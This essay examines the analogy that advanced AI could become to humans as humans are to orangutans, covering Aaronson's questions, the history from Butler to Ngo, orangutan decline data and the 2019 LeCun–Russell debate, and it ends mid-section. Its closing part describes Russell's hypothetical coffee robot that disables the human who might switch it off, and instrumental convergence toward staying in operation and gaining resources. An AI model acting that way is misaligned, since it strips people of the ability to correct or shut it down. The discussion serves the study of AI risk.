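# The orangutan analogy for advanced AI, and whether AI differs in kind from earlier technologies

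## The claim that AI could become to us as we are to orangutans

The orangutan analogy is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could come to have the kind of power over humans that humans have over the other great apes. Orangutans, gorillas, chimpanzees and bonobos survive where people leave them room, and their fate depends more on human choices than on anything they do. Writers have compared people and machines in this way since the nineteenth century, mostly to warn that humans could lose control of their own future. Some also use the comparison to argue that AI is unlike every earlier technology, so the long record of people coping with new inventions gives little reason for reassurance.

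Both uses meet in a sentence by Scott Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023). Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was spending the year at OpenAI, the company that makes the GPT language models, to work on the theory of AI safety. That March more than a thousand people, among them Elon Musk and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the scaling of such models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless researchers first learn to control it, had answered in *TIME* that only a complete shutdown would do. Readers asked Aaronson where he stood. He replied with four questions for the signatories:

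1. Would their reason for a pause have applied to almost any new technology, such as the printing press, radio, aeroplanes or the internet?
2. Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
3. How would anyone ever know that it was safe to start again?
4. Had they been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive until about a week earlier, and if so, how could they now call it a danger to human existence?

Aaronson thought that many of the signatories had no good answers, but that Yudkowsky and those who agree with him did. He called their view the Orthodox position and wrote out the answers for them. In his version, they say that AI differs from every earlier technology because it "could become to us as we are to orangutans". They consider six months far too short but better than nothing. They say scaling will be safe when people understand their AI systems well enough to explain mathematically why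 the systems will do nothing bad. They find GPT-4 terrifying because it is extremely impressive.

Aaronson did not hold this position himself. He found it "intellectually consistent", but the story that begins with training GPT-5 and ends with the death of all life had too many gaps for him to fill in, and he could just as easily imagine GPT-5 saving the world from various stupidities. He still thought that AI might eventually need safeguards like those for nuclear weapons, and that one major tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to make him support a pause. Because the orangutan sentence is a sympathetic outsider's one-line summary, it would be unfair to hold the Orthodox to its exact wording.

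### Why the printing press matters

Take the plainest argument for a pause: nobody yet knows what AI will do, bad people will surely misuse it, so developers should wait. A cautious person could have said the same to Gutenberg. Aaronson wanted anyone who relies on this argument to follow it backwards, and he spelled out where it leads: slowing the printing press to avert Europe's religious wars, radio to prevent the rise of Hitler, home internet to prevent the election of Donald Trump, and trusting the governments of the day to manage every one of these pauses. Few people would sign up to that. (One of his readers, Alexis Hunt, more or less did, replying that there is a case for pausing any technology whose known dangers have outrun the rules, and that eighteen months would be about right.)

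People often estimate the risk of something new by looking at how similar past cases turned out. Forecasters call those cases a reference class. Printing, radio, aeroplanes and the internet all did harm, some of it terrible, but people stayed in charge of them and few would now give them up. If AI belongs in that class, the sensible forecast is that it will also do harm but stay under human control, and that few people will want to give it up.

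Someone who wants to pause AI but would have left the printing press alone has to show that AI differs from all earlier technologies in a way that makes their record a poor guide to it. This is the difference-in-kind claim. Since every technology is new in some respect, the difference has to affect whatever made the earlier cases turn out tolerably. A likely candidate is people's ability to correct harms. When a pamphlet started a riot, the harm came through the people who wrote it and read it, and other people could argue with them, jail them or pass a law. The press itself was never a rival for control. If AI systems could be to people what people are to orangutans, people might no longer be in charge of correcting harms, and their past successes would be weak evidence about the future.

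### From Butler's horses to Ngo's second species

The comparison goes back at least to Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler traced the development of machines from the lever to the engines of the steamship Great Eastern, and predicted that man would in time be "to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man". His version was rather gentle. He chose domestic animals, and he expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, mend them and build new ones. He still called for the destruction of every machine. It is hard to know how much of this he meant. In a letter to Charles Darwin of 11 May 1872, he explained that the chapter on machines in *Erewhon*, the novel that grew out of the newspaper piece, was only meant to show how a person with a little ingenuity can defend an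 absurd proposition. Butler's version doesn't help answer Aaronson's question about the printing press, because it covered every machine, even the pocket watch.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, focused on machines' capacity for thought rather than their mechanical power. He gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), on a BBC radio discussion programme. In a passage that Russell quotes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Turing remarked that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" He added that people should feel humbled as a species even if they kept such machines subservient by cutting the power at the right moments.

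The philosopher Nick Bostrom used wild apes to illustrate a kind of dependence that requires no ill will from the stronger side. According to the Oxford Martin School's description of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and the fate of humans would depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. In this account, humans do have the advantage of making the first move.

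In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell turned the comparison into a problem for AI researchers to solve. He pointed out that the gorilla's ancestors accidentally produced the human lineage around ten million years ago. In a passage that Scott Emmons quotes, he wrote that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell's "gorilla problem" is the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

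Richard Ngo named the second species argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and split it into premises that critics can challenge separately. He argued that people control the world through their intelligence, that AI will overtake them at the tasks by which they keep that control, and that humanity could end up as the second most powerful "species" on Earth. In 2024 Joe Carlsmith, another writer on AI risk, called the argument "very far from airtight logic" but a good intuition pump, and summarised it as the advice that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a wiki page from AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues arguments about AI, collects his remarks and several earlier versions of the argument.

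### The argument in five lines

Written out with orangutans in place of gorillas, the argument looks like this:

1. Humans control the future of the other great apes.
2. They do so because of their superior cognition.
3. AI will exceed human cognition by a comparable margin.
4. AI will act on aims of its own.
5. Therefore, humans may lose control of their future to AI.

The short version on the AI Impacts page has no counterpart to premise 4. In that version, humans dominate because they are cognitively superior, AI will be superior to humans, and so humans will lose control. This leaves a gap, because a system could be better than people at every intellectual task and still do nothing until someone asked it a question. Ngo fills the gap with two premises. The first is that people will build AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps and choose their own actions, and that these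 agents will have large-scale goals. The second is that those goals will conflict with human ones, that is, alignment will fail by default. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people want. The second premise is needed because an agent whose large-scale goals matched ours would act on its own without taking anything we wanted to keep.

Ngo also ranked his premises by how confident he was in each, given the ones before it. He was most confident that people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves, followed by the premise that misaligned agents would lead to loss of control, and then the premise that the systems will be misaligned. He was least confident that they will be agents with large-scale goals. In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, he conceded that his discussion of AI goals may have relied too much on treating machines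 like people. Ngo's own assessment therefore makes premise 4 the weakest part of the argument.

The history of orangutans and humans can test premises 1 and 2. The main issue for premise 3 is how AI would get from human level to a gap like the one between humans and apes, or whether large numbers of AIs could make up for the lack of such a gap. The writer Holden Karnofsky has argued that they could, using a count of copies. Russell and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued over premise 4 in 2019, and a break-in at the software company Hugging Face in July 2026 provides a concrete case for it. Electricity, nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA bear on the claim that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies. The open letters of 2023 to 2026 show what people have wanted to do about the conclusion, and an AI Impacts poll shows how persuasive people find the analogy, but not whether it is sound.

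### Two claims that come apart

None of the five lines is about earlier technologies. Aaronson's sentence joins the orangutan claim and the claim that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies with a "because", so readers can easily take evidence for one as evidence for the other.

AI could differ from every earlier technology without ever dominating anyone. For example, AI systems might do most of the world's intellectual work but act only on request. No earlier invention resembles that, and people would still be in control, though perhaps not the same people as before. Ngo allows for something similar. He writes that even if the second species argument is wrong, AI will probably transform society, and that it might favour attackers over defenders in computer security or concentrate economic power in fewer hands. Those would be changes in relations among humans, which the orangutan analogy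 does not cover.

A relation like the one between humans and apes can arise without technology, since nobody invented humans. A reader who commented on Aaronson's post as flergalwit suggested that the nearest comparison for superintelligent AI is designer babies, a line of people bred to far exceed everyone else's abilities, which almost nobody thinks it wise to create. Both cases raise the worry that a more capable party with its own interests will arrive, though designer babies involve no machine. On this view, AI is special among technologies because it is the one that might become such a party, and the fact that it is software is incidental.

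The two claims also play different roles in an argument for urgency. The difference-in-kind claim alone only removes a source of reassurance. If the record of printing and radio is no guide to AI, we have no estimate of the danger, which is not the same as a high estimate. The orangutan analogy identifies a particular danger, but only to the extent that premises 2 to 4 hold, and a difference in kind between AI and earlier technologies does not make any of those premises more likely.

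### How large a gap

"Human-level AI" usually means AI that can do roughly what a capable human can do across most intellectual work. Such a system would be about as capable relative to us as we are relative to each other. The orangutan analogy requires a far more capable system, so even a well-founded forecast that human-level AI will arrive soon does not establish premise 3.

*Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), treats the step from human-level AI to systems far beyond it as a hypothesis that needs its own argument. It also describes three ways AI systems might gain great power. They might be vastly better than people at the tasks that bring power ("supercapability"). They might be very numerous, since software is easy to copy, and seize power by cooperating ("supernumerosity"). Or people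 might hand them power because they are useful, as when an army lets AI fly its drones. Only supercapability bears much resemblance to what happened to orangutans. They never faced a huge population of their mental equals, and they never gave humans control of the forest in order to have it run more efficiently. Losing control in either of the other two ways would also be bad, but the analogy does not predict it.

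People who expect a large gap agree little on its size. Russell speaks only of substantially greater intelligence. *Book Review: Human Compatible*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, says he argues for a much weaker proposition than Bostrom does, one that doesn't require a sudden leap in capability. But the review also highlights a line Russell quotes from the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who imagined machine minds whose affairs are to human concerns as ours are to those of bacteria. The gap between humans and orangutans is somewhere between the gaps Russell and Moravec describe.

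Some critics deny that the size of the intelligence gap means anything. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees either, yet this does not help the chimpanzees. His reply shows that a species can become dominant without being better on every dimension, but it does not establish which dimensions matter. AI Impacts notes that calculators are better than people at arithmetic but do not dominate them. David Leslie, who reviewed Russell's book for *Nature*, found its account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent" and was not persuaded that a second intelligent species will ever arrive. Bales and colleagues avoid some of these objections by dropping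 general intelligence and asking only whether a system is highly capable at the various tasks that are useful for gaining power. Premise 3 is easier to defend in that form, provided one can say what those tasks are.

### How philosophers judge an argument by analogy

An argument by analogy starts from a source case that resembles a target case in certain respects, and concludes that the target plausibly shares some further feature of the source. Here the source is humans and apes, the target is AI and humans, and the further feature is that the stronger party controls the weaker party's future.

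Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge an argument from analogy, because even a perfect resemblance can have no bearing on the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" follows exactly the same logical rules among swans as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of one colour tend to flock together, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments come in groups.

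Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, required a causal link in the source case between the shared features and the feature being inferred in the target case. Paul Bartha's more recent approach requires a clear connection between them in the source case, but it need not be causal. It also requires that no critical difference prevent the same connection from holding in the target case. In a review of Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, Kenny Easwaran gives the working rule that the two cases must share at least one critical feature and must not be known to differ on any critical feature. Other differences weaken the analogy without defeating it.

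Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets illustrates the rule. Reid noted that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, rotate and in several cases have moons. Later scientists asked what life on Earth requires. The argument weakened when they found that Mars lacks liquid water, and recovered when they found that it had water several billion years ago.

On Bartha's account, an analogy that passes the test makes its conclusion plausible, in the sense of worth investigating, but does little to show that the conclusion is probable. Ngo's defence of the second species argument is consistent with this. He distinguishes how likely the argument is to be correct from how seriously we should take it, and illustrates the difference with an example from Russell. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within a century, humanity should prepare, even with doubts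 about the message and about whether the aliens were hostile. Ngo warns against applying this reasoning to a chance of catastrophe much below one per cent. His reasoning seems right as an argument for research. But a pause has drawbacks of its own, so anyone proposing one would need at least a rough probability for the conclusion, which the analogy cannot provide.

If the future of the apes is in human hands because humans are better at solving problems, then an AI much better than humans at solving problems would share the critical feature. Ngo suspects that this is only part of the explanation, and that intelligence would have got humans nowhere without their "relentless drive to survive and thrive". In that case AI would need something that plays the role of this drive, and the argument would depend more on premise 4 than on premise 3. Independence may matter as well. Humans never relied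 on orangutans for anything, but Butler's machines relied on people even to reproduce, and today's AI systems run on chips and electricity that people supply. People can also train and test AI systems before releasing them, which orangutans could not do with the first humans. These differences are real, but they may not be critical. Butler already allowed that machines might one day reproduce without help, and the chance to train and test AI is only useful if the people who build it know how to align it.

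AI Impacts lists a further possibility, that humans owe their dominance less to the power of individual brains than to their ability to communicate and to store information in culture and artefacts. The same page says that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but that it is not clear they dominate moths in any sense, which is a counterexample to the idea that a large enough advantage in intelligence guarantees dominance.

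## Orangutans and humans: how one ape came to control the others

Premise 1 was that humans control the future of the other great apes, and premise 2 was that humans do so because of their superior cognition. Orangutans are a good test of both because biologists have followed their decline closely since the late 1990s.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the standard list of threatened species, classes all three orangutan species as Critically Endangered. Bornean orangutans live on Borneo, which Indonesia shares with Malaysia and Brunei. Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans live in northern Sumatra, and taxonomists separated the two only in 2017.

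### Counting nests

Orangutans are hard to spot in the canopy, but they build one or two fresh nests a day, so surveyors count nests instead. They walk a straight line through the forest, record each nest they see and measure how far it is from the line, which lets them estimate how many they missed. Then they convert nests into animals:

orangutans per km² = nests per km² ÷ (p × r × t)

Here p is the share of the population that builds nests, r is the number of nests each builder makes per day, and t is the number of days a nest lasts. *Population status of Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans* (Hadi, Siregar and colleagues, June 2026), the newest survey of Sumatra, uses 0.89 for p, 1.8 for r, and values from 142.9 to 284.8 days for t, depending on elevation and soil. Where t is 194.4 days, one orangutan corresponds to about 311 standing nests. If nests there lasted twice as long, the same count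 would mean half as many orangutans. Nest surveys therefore measure change better than totals, as long as decay times hold steady.

*Global demand for natural resources eliminated more than 100,000 Bornean orangutans* (Voigt, Wich and colleagues, 2018) pooled surveys made between 1999 and 2015. Observers on foot and in the air had covered 4,316 kilometres and seen 36,555 nests. Nests per kilometre fell from 22.5 to 10.1 over the period. Voigt and colleagues modelled how orangutan density varied with climate, forest cover and human population, and used the model to estimate density in areas without surveys. They estimated a loss of 148,500 orangutans, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48,100 to 252,300. The "more than 100,000" in the title is well below the central estimate, but the interval also includes a loss of only 50,000.

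The size of the original population is also in dispute. Press Herald reported that some experts doubted there had been so many Bornean orangutans in 1999. Erik Meijaard, who took part in the study, told Taipei Times (2018) that current estimates for Borneo ranged from 75,000 to 100,000. The subspecies figures from Voigt and colleagues, as listed in *Asian great ape population decline by taxon in descending order of abundance*, add up to about 134,000. Older estimates vary even more. A table in *First integrative trend analysis for a great ape species in Borneo* lists 1,000 to 4,000 animals for the 1960s and 37,000 to 156,000 for the 1980s, surely because people had searched more thoroughly, not because the population had grown. The fall in nests per kilometre is firmer evidence of a decline. Voigt and colleagues point out that nests would have had to start decaying twice as fast to produce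 that fall without a loss of orangutans, and they found no sign of that.

Hadi and colleagues found 1,238 nests along 198 kilometres of transect on Sumatra. To measure the trend, they reanalysed the previous survey's data on the same map grid as their own.

| Species | Latest range-wide estimate | Years surveyed | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bornean | about 134,000 (Voigt and colleagues) | 1999–2015 | down by about half, 1999–2015 |
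| Sumatran | 11,694 (Hadi and colleagues) | 2021–2023 | down 19.5%, 2011–2023 |
| Tapanuli | 716 (Hadi and colleagues) | 2021–2023 | no reliable trend |

Indonesia's deputy forestry minister applied the 19.5 per cent decline to both orangutan species on Sumatra, according to The Jakarta Post's *Sumatran, Tapanuli orangutan populations down nearly 20%, Forestry Ministry says* (2026). The figure applies only to the Sumatran orangutan, because the earlier survey did not cover the Tapanuli range systematically. It is slightly uncertain even for the Sumatran orangutan, because nests per kilometre fell by 37 per cent, far more than the modelled population, and Hadi and colleagues suspect that their teams missed some nests directly above the line they were walking.

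These counts are already out of date for the Tapanuli orangutan. In November 2025, a cyclone set off about 50,000 landslides in the largest part of its range. Meijaard, Wafiy and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme rainfall further endangers the world’s rarest great ape*, laid satellite images of the landslide scars over an older map of orangutan density and estimated that about 58 animals (range 18 to 120) were in the areas hit. They assume that all of these animals died, though the press has reported only one body. Even the low estimate would matter, because orangutans give birth only once every six to nine years, and population studies suggest that sustained extra losses above 1 per cent a year, about seven animals, would eventually drive the species extinct.

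### Chainsaws and air rifles

Most of the orangutans that disappeared from Borneo had lived in forest that was still standing, either untouched or selectively logged, where numbers fell by roughly half. Voigt and colleagues attribute only about 9 per cent of the island's total loss to deforestation and plantations. Where people cleared forest or planted oil palm in Kalimantan (Indonesian Borneo) and Sabah (a Malaysian state on the island), 63 to 75 per cent of the orangutans disappeared, but not many had lived in those areas to begin with.

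Voigt and colleagues consider killing the most likely explanation, since nobody had seen signs of a deadly epidemic. Interview surveys suggest that people in Kalimantan killed an average of 2,256 orangutans a year, or about 36,000 over sixteen years, compared with an estimated loss of 93,000 from Kalimantan's standing forests. The two figures need not match, because a female's death also removes all the young she would have had, and the estimate of the loss has a very wide uncertainty interval. Still, the gap leaves room for doubt about either the cause or the size of the loss. The map of hunting pressure in Voigt and colleagues' model did not help predict where orangutans were scarce, although human population density did.

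Bower's *In Borneo, hunting emerges as a key threat to endangered orangutans* reports that people kill orangutans for food or to keep them away from crops. The pet trade adds to these deaths, because a hunter nearly always has to kill a mother to take her infant. Hadi and colleagues cite government records showing that officials in northern Sumatra confiscated 57 orangutans from private owners between 2012 and 2024, most of them four years old or younger.

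Habitat seems to matter more on Sumatra than on Borneo. Forest loss accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in decline among Sumatra's separate populations. I would not rely on that figure, because it depends heavily on Tripa, a peat swamp that lost half its forest to oil palm. The surveyors had no permit to work there, so the estimate for Tripa comes entirely from a model that uses forest to predict orangutan numbers.

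### What protection has bought

Indonesia and Malaysia protect orangutans by law, and 82 per cent of Sumatra's orangutans live in forest with some formal protection. Yet in Trumon–Singkil, where more than nine in ten orangutans live under the strictest category of protection, numbers still fell by about 17 per cent between 2011 and 2023. Annual forest loss across the Sumatran range dropped by about a third after 2016 but rose again in 2023. Hadi and colleagues conclude that conservation has slowed the decline in some regions but has not stopped it.

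In some places, orangutans have gained room because people decided to give it to them. In one protected area of Sarawak, in Malaysian Borneo, the population rose from 115 to 167 in about a decade, according to The Star's *Orangutan population improving at Sungai Menyang Special Conservation Area, says WWF-Malaysia* (2026). DayakDaily's *Wild orangutan population in Ulu Sungai Menyang, Batang Ai, shows significant rise* credits ranger schemes and tourism that gave local communities a share of the benefits. After the 2025 cyclone, the Indonesian government temporarily halted mining, oil palm and hydropower projects in the Tapanuli orangutan's range.

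### Control with nobody in charge

People did not have to want fewer orangutans to cause this decline. They wanted timber, palm oil, meat or undamaged crops, and the decline of the species is a by-product of those aims. The killing of individual animals is sometimes deliberate, as when a farmer shoots an orangutan among his fruit trees. As in Bostrom's version of the analogy, the stronger party needed no malice, but it did need aims that the weaker party obstructed or could be used to satisfy. The orangutans' history therefore does not remove the need to argue for premise 4.

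The decline has also been slow. Ancrenaz, Gumal and colleagues estimate in the IUCN assessment *Pongo pygmaeus (Bornean Orangutan)* that Bornean orangutans declined by more than 60 per cent between 1950 and 2010. Hunting and habitat fragmentation were already shrinking the Tapanuli orangutan's range before industrial logging began in the 1970s. People therefore had decades to notice the problem and, in places, change course. The analogy doesn't imply that humans would have decades, or that anyone would use that time to help us.

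Finally, "control" is too strong a word for what humans have over orangutans. Governments have outlawed killing them, but it continues. Hanung (2026), in *Forest loss, wildfires put orangutans at high extinction risk*, describes Bornean orangutans choking on haze from forest and peatland fires, which is hardly an outcome anyone chose. The cyclone, too, was partly a human product. Meijaard and colleagues cite an estimate that global warming has made extreme rainfall in the region 9 to 50 per cent more intense. Orangutans depend on what humans do, but humans have never agreed on a policy towards them. The same could be true of people and AI. A large number of AI systems would not need a common plan to harm people, just as loggers, farmers and poachers harmed orangutans without one.

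### What toddlers do better than apes

Premise 2 is about how humans came to control the other apes. If superior cognition is the answer, it helps to know which parts of human cognition are superior.

Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. They chose children of that age because toddlers have some language but no schooling. Half of the tests were about the physical world: remembering where a reward was hidden, tracking it as containers moved, telling which of two quantities was larger, and choosing a tool that would work. The other half were social, and included copying a solution someone had just demonstrated, using a pointing gesture to find food, and working out what another person was trying to do.

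On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both succeeded in about 68 per cent of trials, and orangutans in about 59 per cent. On the social tasks, children succeeded in about 74 per cent, and both ape species in only about a third. Herrmann and colleagues took this as support for their cultural intelligence hypothesis, according to which humans evolved special skills for learning from other members of their group and owe much of their later advantage to those skills.

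The comparison is not perfectly fair, because a human did the pointing and demonstrating for every participant, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The tie at finding hidden food was also between toddlers and adult chimpanzees, so it is little evidence of how adult humans compare with chimpanzees at physical reasoning. The uneven results are still informative, because if humans simply had more of some all-purpose intelligence, we would expect the children to be ahead on both halves.

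### Knowledge that outlives its inventors

These findings fit the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's broader account of human success in *The Secret of Our Success*, which a reader summarises in the discussion below *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post about the analogy between AI and apes. On this account, individual intelligence is not enough to explain what humans can do. People copy what works, improve it slightly and pass it on, and over many generations this produces techniques that nobody could have invented alone. For example, most people can learn arithmetic with Arabic numerals, but very few would have thought of them.

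Over time this process also changed human bodies. Once people could cook and grind food, they could manage with smaller stomachs and feed bigger brains, which made them better at learning from each other. The process can also reverse, and some groups that became small and isolated forgot how to make complicated things such as boats. European explorers stranded in unfamiliar country often died where local people lived comfortably, even though the explorers' brains were just as good.

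Our species is about 200,000 years old, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000. For most of their existence, humans with much the same brains as ours had no great power over other apes, which is hard to explain unless human power grew through culture. David Chapman, whom another reader quotes in the same discussion, uses this against the whole literature on AI risk. He argues that we therefore have no reason to assume that greater intelligence would bring superhuman powers.

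The cultural account is better understood as a more specific version of premise 2 than as a rival to it. It specifies which cognitive advantage mattered, and adds that the advantage took a very long time and a lot of people to produce results. Imitation as good as that of humans is itself a cognitive ability, and a chimpanzee that grew up in a university town would not pick up physics. Some people therefore take the account further than the evidence supports, including one participant in the discussion who claims that a single human and a single chimpanzee are about equally intelligent and that imitation is the only difference between them.

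### Vinding's steps that cannot be repeated

Magnus Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* uses the cultural account to challenge the analogy. He argues that modern humans have two things that chimpanzees lack entirely. The first is symbolic language, which lets people represent and develop complex ideas. Humans can predict the motion of the planets very accurately, while chimpanzees have no physics at all. The second is cumulative technology. Many animals use sticks and stones, but only humans keep improving on their ancestors' tools.

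According to Vinding, no successor can repeat these steps. An AI could predict the planets' motion more accurately than we can, or harvest more energy than we do, but it would be improving on abilities we already have. A better biology would be a far smaller advance over ours than ours was over having none. He adds that both steps took place among large numbers of people over thousands of years, not inside an individual brain. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to expect one machine with a better "brain" to leap ahead of everyone else by itself.

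He borrows a related point from the economist Robin Hanson, who was responding to the idea that future machines will be "as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish". Hanson says goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem unable to think abstractly about anything. Humans can think abstractly, and they have entire sciences of minds, from computer science to the study of animal behaviour, so they can reason about the general nature of minds much more capable than their own. Unlike orangutans, which have no theory of loggers, people already have theories of AI, even if many of them turn out to be wrong.

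I think Vinding and Hanson are right about comprehension. People who say that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to apes sometimes mean that we could not begin to understand what it was doing, and the history of the apes does not support that. But the orangutan analogy is about power, and understanding another party in general terms does not enable anyone to stop it. European empires conquered societies whose members had language, technology and as much capacity for abstract thought as the Europeans, and many of the conquered understood very well what was happening to them. Disease and local alliances helped the Europeans, but differences in weapons, ships and organisation also helped them a good deal, and none of those differences came from a basic ability that the conquered lacked entirely.

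The orangutans' own history poses the same problem for Vinding. Humans on Borneo had language and cumulative technology long before 1950. Orangutan numbers have fallen greatly since then, as the human population grew, roads spread and markets for timber and palm oil expanded. Vinding would have to count all of these as merely quantitative changes. The cognitive gap between humans and orangutans is about the same as it was in 1950, but humans can now do more with it.

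Vinding's case against a sudden leap by one isolated system is stronger. If power comes from accumulated knowledge and tools spread across a whole society, a single clever machine starts with little power. But people could also lose control gradually, to many systems, and Vinding says his argument is no reason for complacency about AI.

### Leopards, moths and a sample of one

Another objection, which doesn't depend on culture, is that the smarter party won't necessarily win. The elephants and moths from AI Impacts were one counterexample. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, which its writer introduces as "underinformed musings", gives a better one, because the two animals in it do come into conflict. Chimpanzees share parts of Africa with leopards and are presumably more intelligent, yet leopards quite often kill them. The writer knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal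 in an area controls it or wipes out whatever threatens it. Humans are the one clear case, and one case isn't normally enough to establish a trend.

The post suggests that animals on one side of a qualitative threshold beat those on the other, while differences in intelligence between animals on the same side matter little. The writer considers it an open question whether another such threshold separates humans from future AI, and has seen no good reason to be 90 per cent confident that one does.

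The objection weakens the analogy but does not refute it. One case can be good evidence if we understand how it worked, and we know a fair amount about how humans came to control orangutans. The cultural account also explains the exceptions. Neither elephants nor chimpanzees build up technology over generations, so their extra intelligence never turns into farms, guns or chainsaws. But this explanation makes the argument harder to extend to AI. If crossing the threshold was what mattered, and humans have already crossed it, then the history of the apes doesn't show what happens when another party is further past it than we are.

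Another participant uses game theory to argue that the cleverer side can lose even a direct contest. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses face, but if neither swerves both die. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel will beat a rational opponent, however brilliant, because the opponent's best remaining move is to swerve. A less capable party can therefore sometimes win by limiting its own options, but only if it can credibly threaten serious damage. Orangutans have never been able to threaten humans in this way. Humans can threaten AI systems for as long as they can switch off the power, so in this respect they are in a much better position than orangutans.

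### AI systems that start with our libraries

If humans came to control orangutans because of accumulated knowledge, AI already has the human advantage. Language models learn from far more human writing than any person could read in a lifetime, so they start with most of what human culture has written down.

AI systems may also be better placed than humans to add to human knowledge. A human expert takes twenty or thirty years to train, and much of what they know is lost when they die. Someone can copy a trained AI system and have it running elsewhere within minutes, with everything it has learned intact. Results that now take decades to get from one academic field to another could reach every copy almost at once. If humans came to dominate other apes by being unusually good at sharing what they learned, the analogy with AI is closer, because AI may have the same kind of advantage over humans.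 AI would have no comparable advantage if human success came from our hands or our stamina.

The post has a fair answer to this. AI systems may accumulate knowledge better than people do, but the difference between doing it well and doing it very well could be much smaller than the difference between doing it and not doing it. This is Vinding's point in another form. One participant replies by imagining that he wakes up for one day each month while everyone else carries on as usual. He would still have language, science and a human brain, but within a few of his own days he would be hopelessly out of touch. A large enough difference in speed could put people in that position even if the AI did no new kind of thinking.

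The strength of this argument depends on whether AI systems need people to keep supplying knowledge. Another commenter suspects that language models owe much of their ability to the culture they absorb, and that the same computers and code would have achieved very little in 1950, with no internet to learn from. To control us as we control orangutans, AI systems would also have to test ideas against the world, keep the ones that work and pass them on to other AI systems, with people contributing less and less.

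### Premises 1 and 2, reworded

Premise 1 holds if it means that the future of orangutans now depends on what humans do, but not if it means that humans jointly decide that future. They have shown very little ability to do so, even where the law is clear.

Premise 2 still holds, but with a narrower cause. Humans came to control the other apes because they can learn from one another well enough for knowledge to build up, and because it did build up until there were enough people with enough tools to empty a forest. This makes premise 3 harder to satisfy, because AI would have to surpass human society with all its institutions and machines. A system that outperforms every individual expert could still fall far short of that, just as one brilliant human alone on Borneo 100,000 years ago would not have endangered orangutans as a species.

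## Whether a more capable mind would want control: the 2019 exchange between LeCun and Russell

Premise 4 was that AI will act on aims of its own. LeCun, who was Facebook's chief AI scientist in 2019, thought people find this plausible only because they judge machines by their own species. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in *Scientific American* on 26 September 2019, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't supply them. Natural selection gave animals an instinct to survive, and among our primate ancestors intelligence also helped individuals to dominate others, so humans tend to assume that intelligence and dominance go together. AI systems have no such history, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. The psychologist Steven Pinker had earlier made a similar case, complaining in a passage quoted in *Fear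 our new robot overlords* (2016) that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

LeCun and Zador took their evidence from other clever animals. Female Asian elephants live in close-knit groups without a clear dominance hierarchy. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance, although males sometimes fight over them. LeCun and Zador concluded that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

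They may well be right about that urge, but the orangutan analogy doesn't depend on it. The loggers and farmers of Borneo had no wish to rule orangutans. Premise 4 requires only that a machine's aims conflict with ours, and Russell argued that a machine could acquire such aims without any instinct for power.

### Fetching the coffee

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Russell, Bengio and others argued with him in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. Russell described a toy Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions to collect as much reward as it can. In it, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

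Say the reward is 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and the human switches the robot off with probability p. The robot can do one of two things:

- go straight for the coffee, with an expected reward of 1 − p
- press the button and then fetch the coffee, with an expected reward of 1

Pressing the button is better whenever p is above zero, even if p is one in a million. The robot presses the button because it can't deliver coffee once it is off, not because it hates anyone or values its own survival.

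This is a simple case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and Bostrom later listed such aims. An agent with almost any final goal has reason to stay in operation, keep that goal unchanged, become more capable and gain resources, because each makes the goal easier to reach. Another participant in the thread, Elliot Olds, gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. It would also do worse if someone shut it down.

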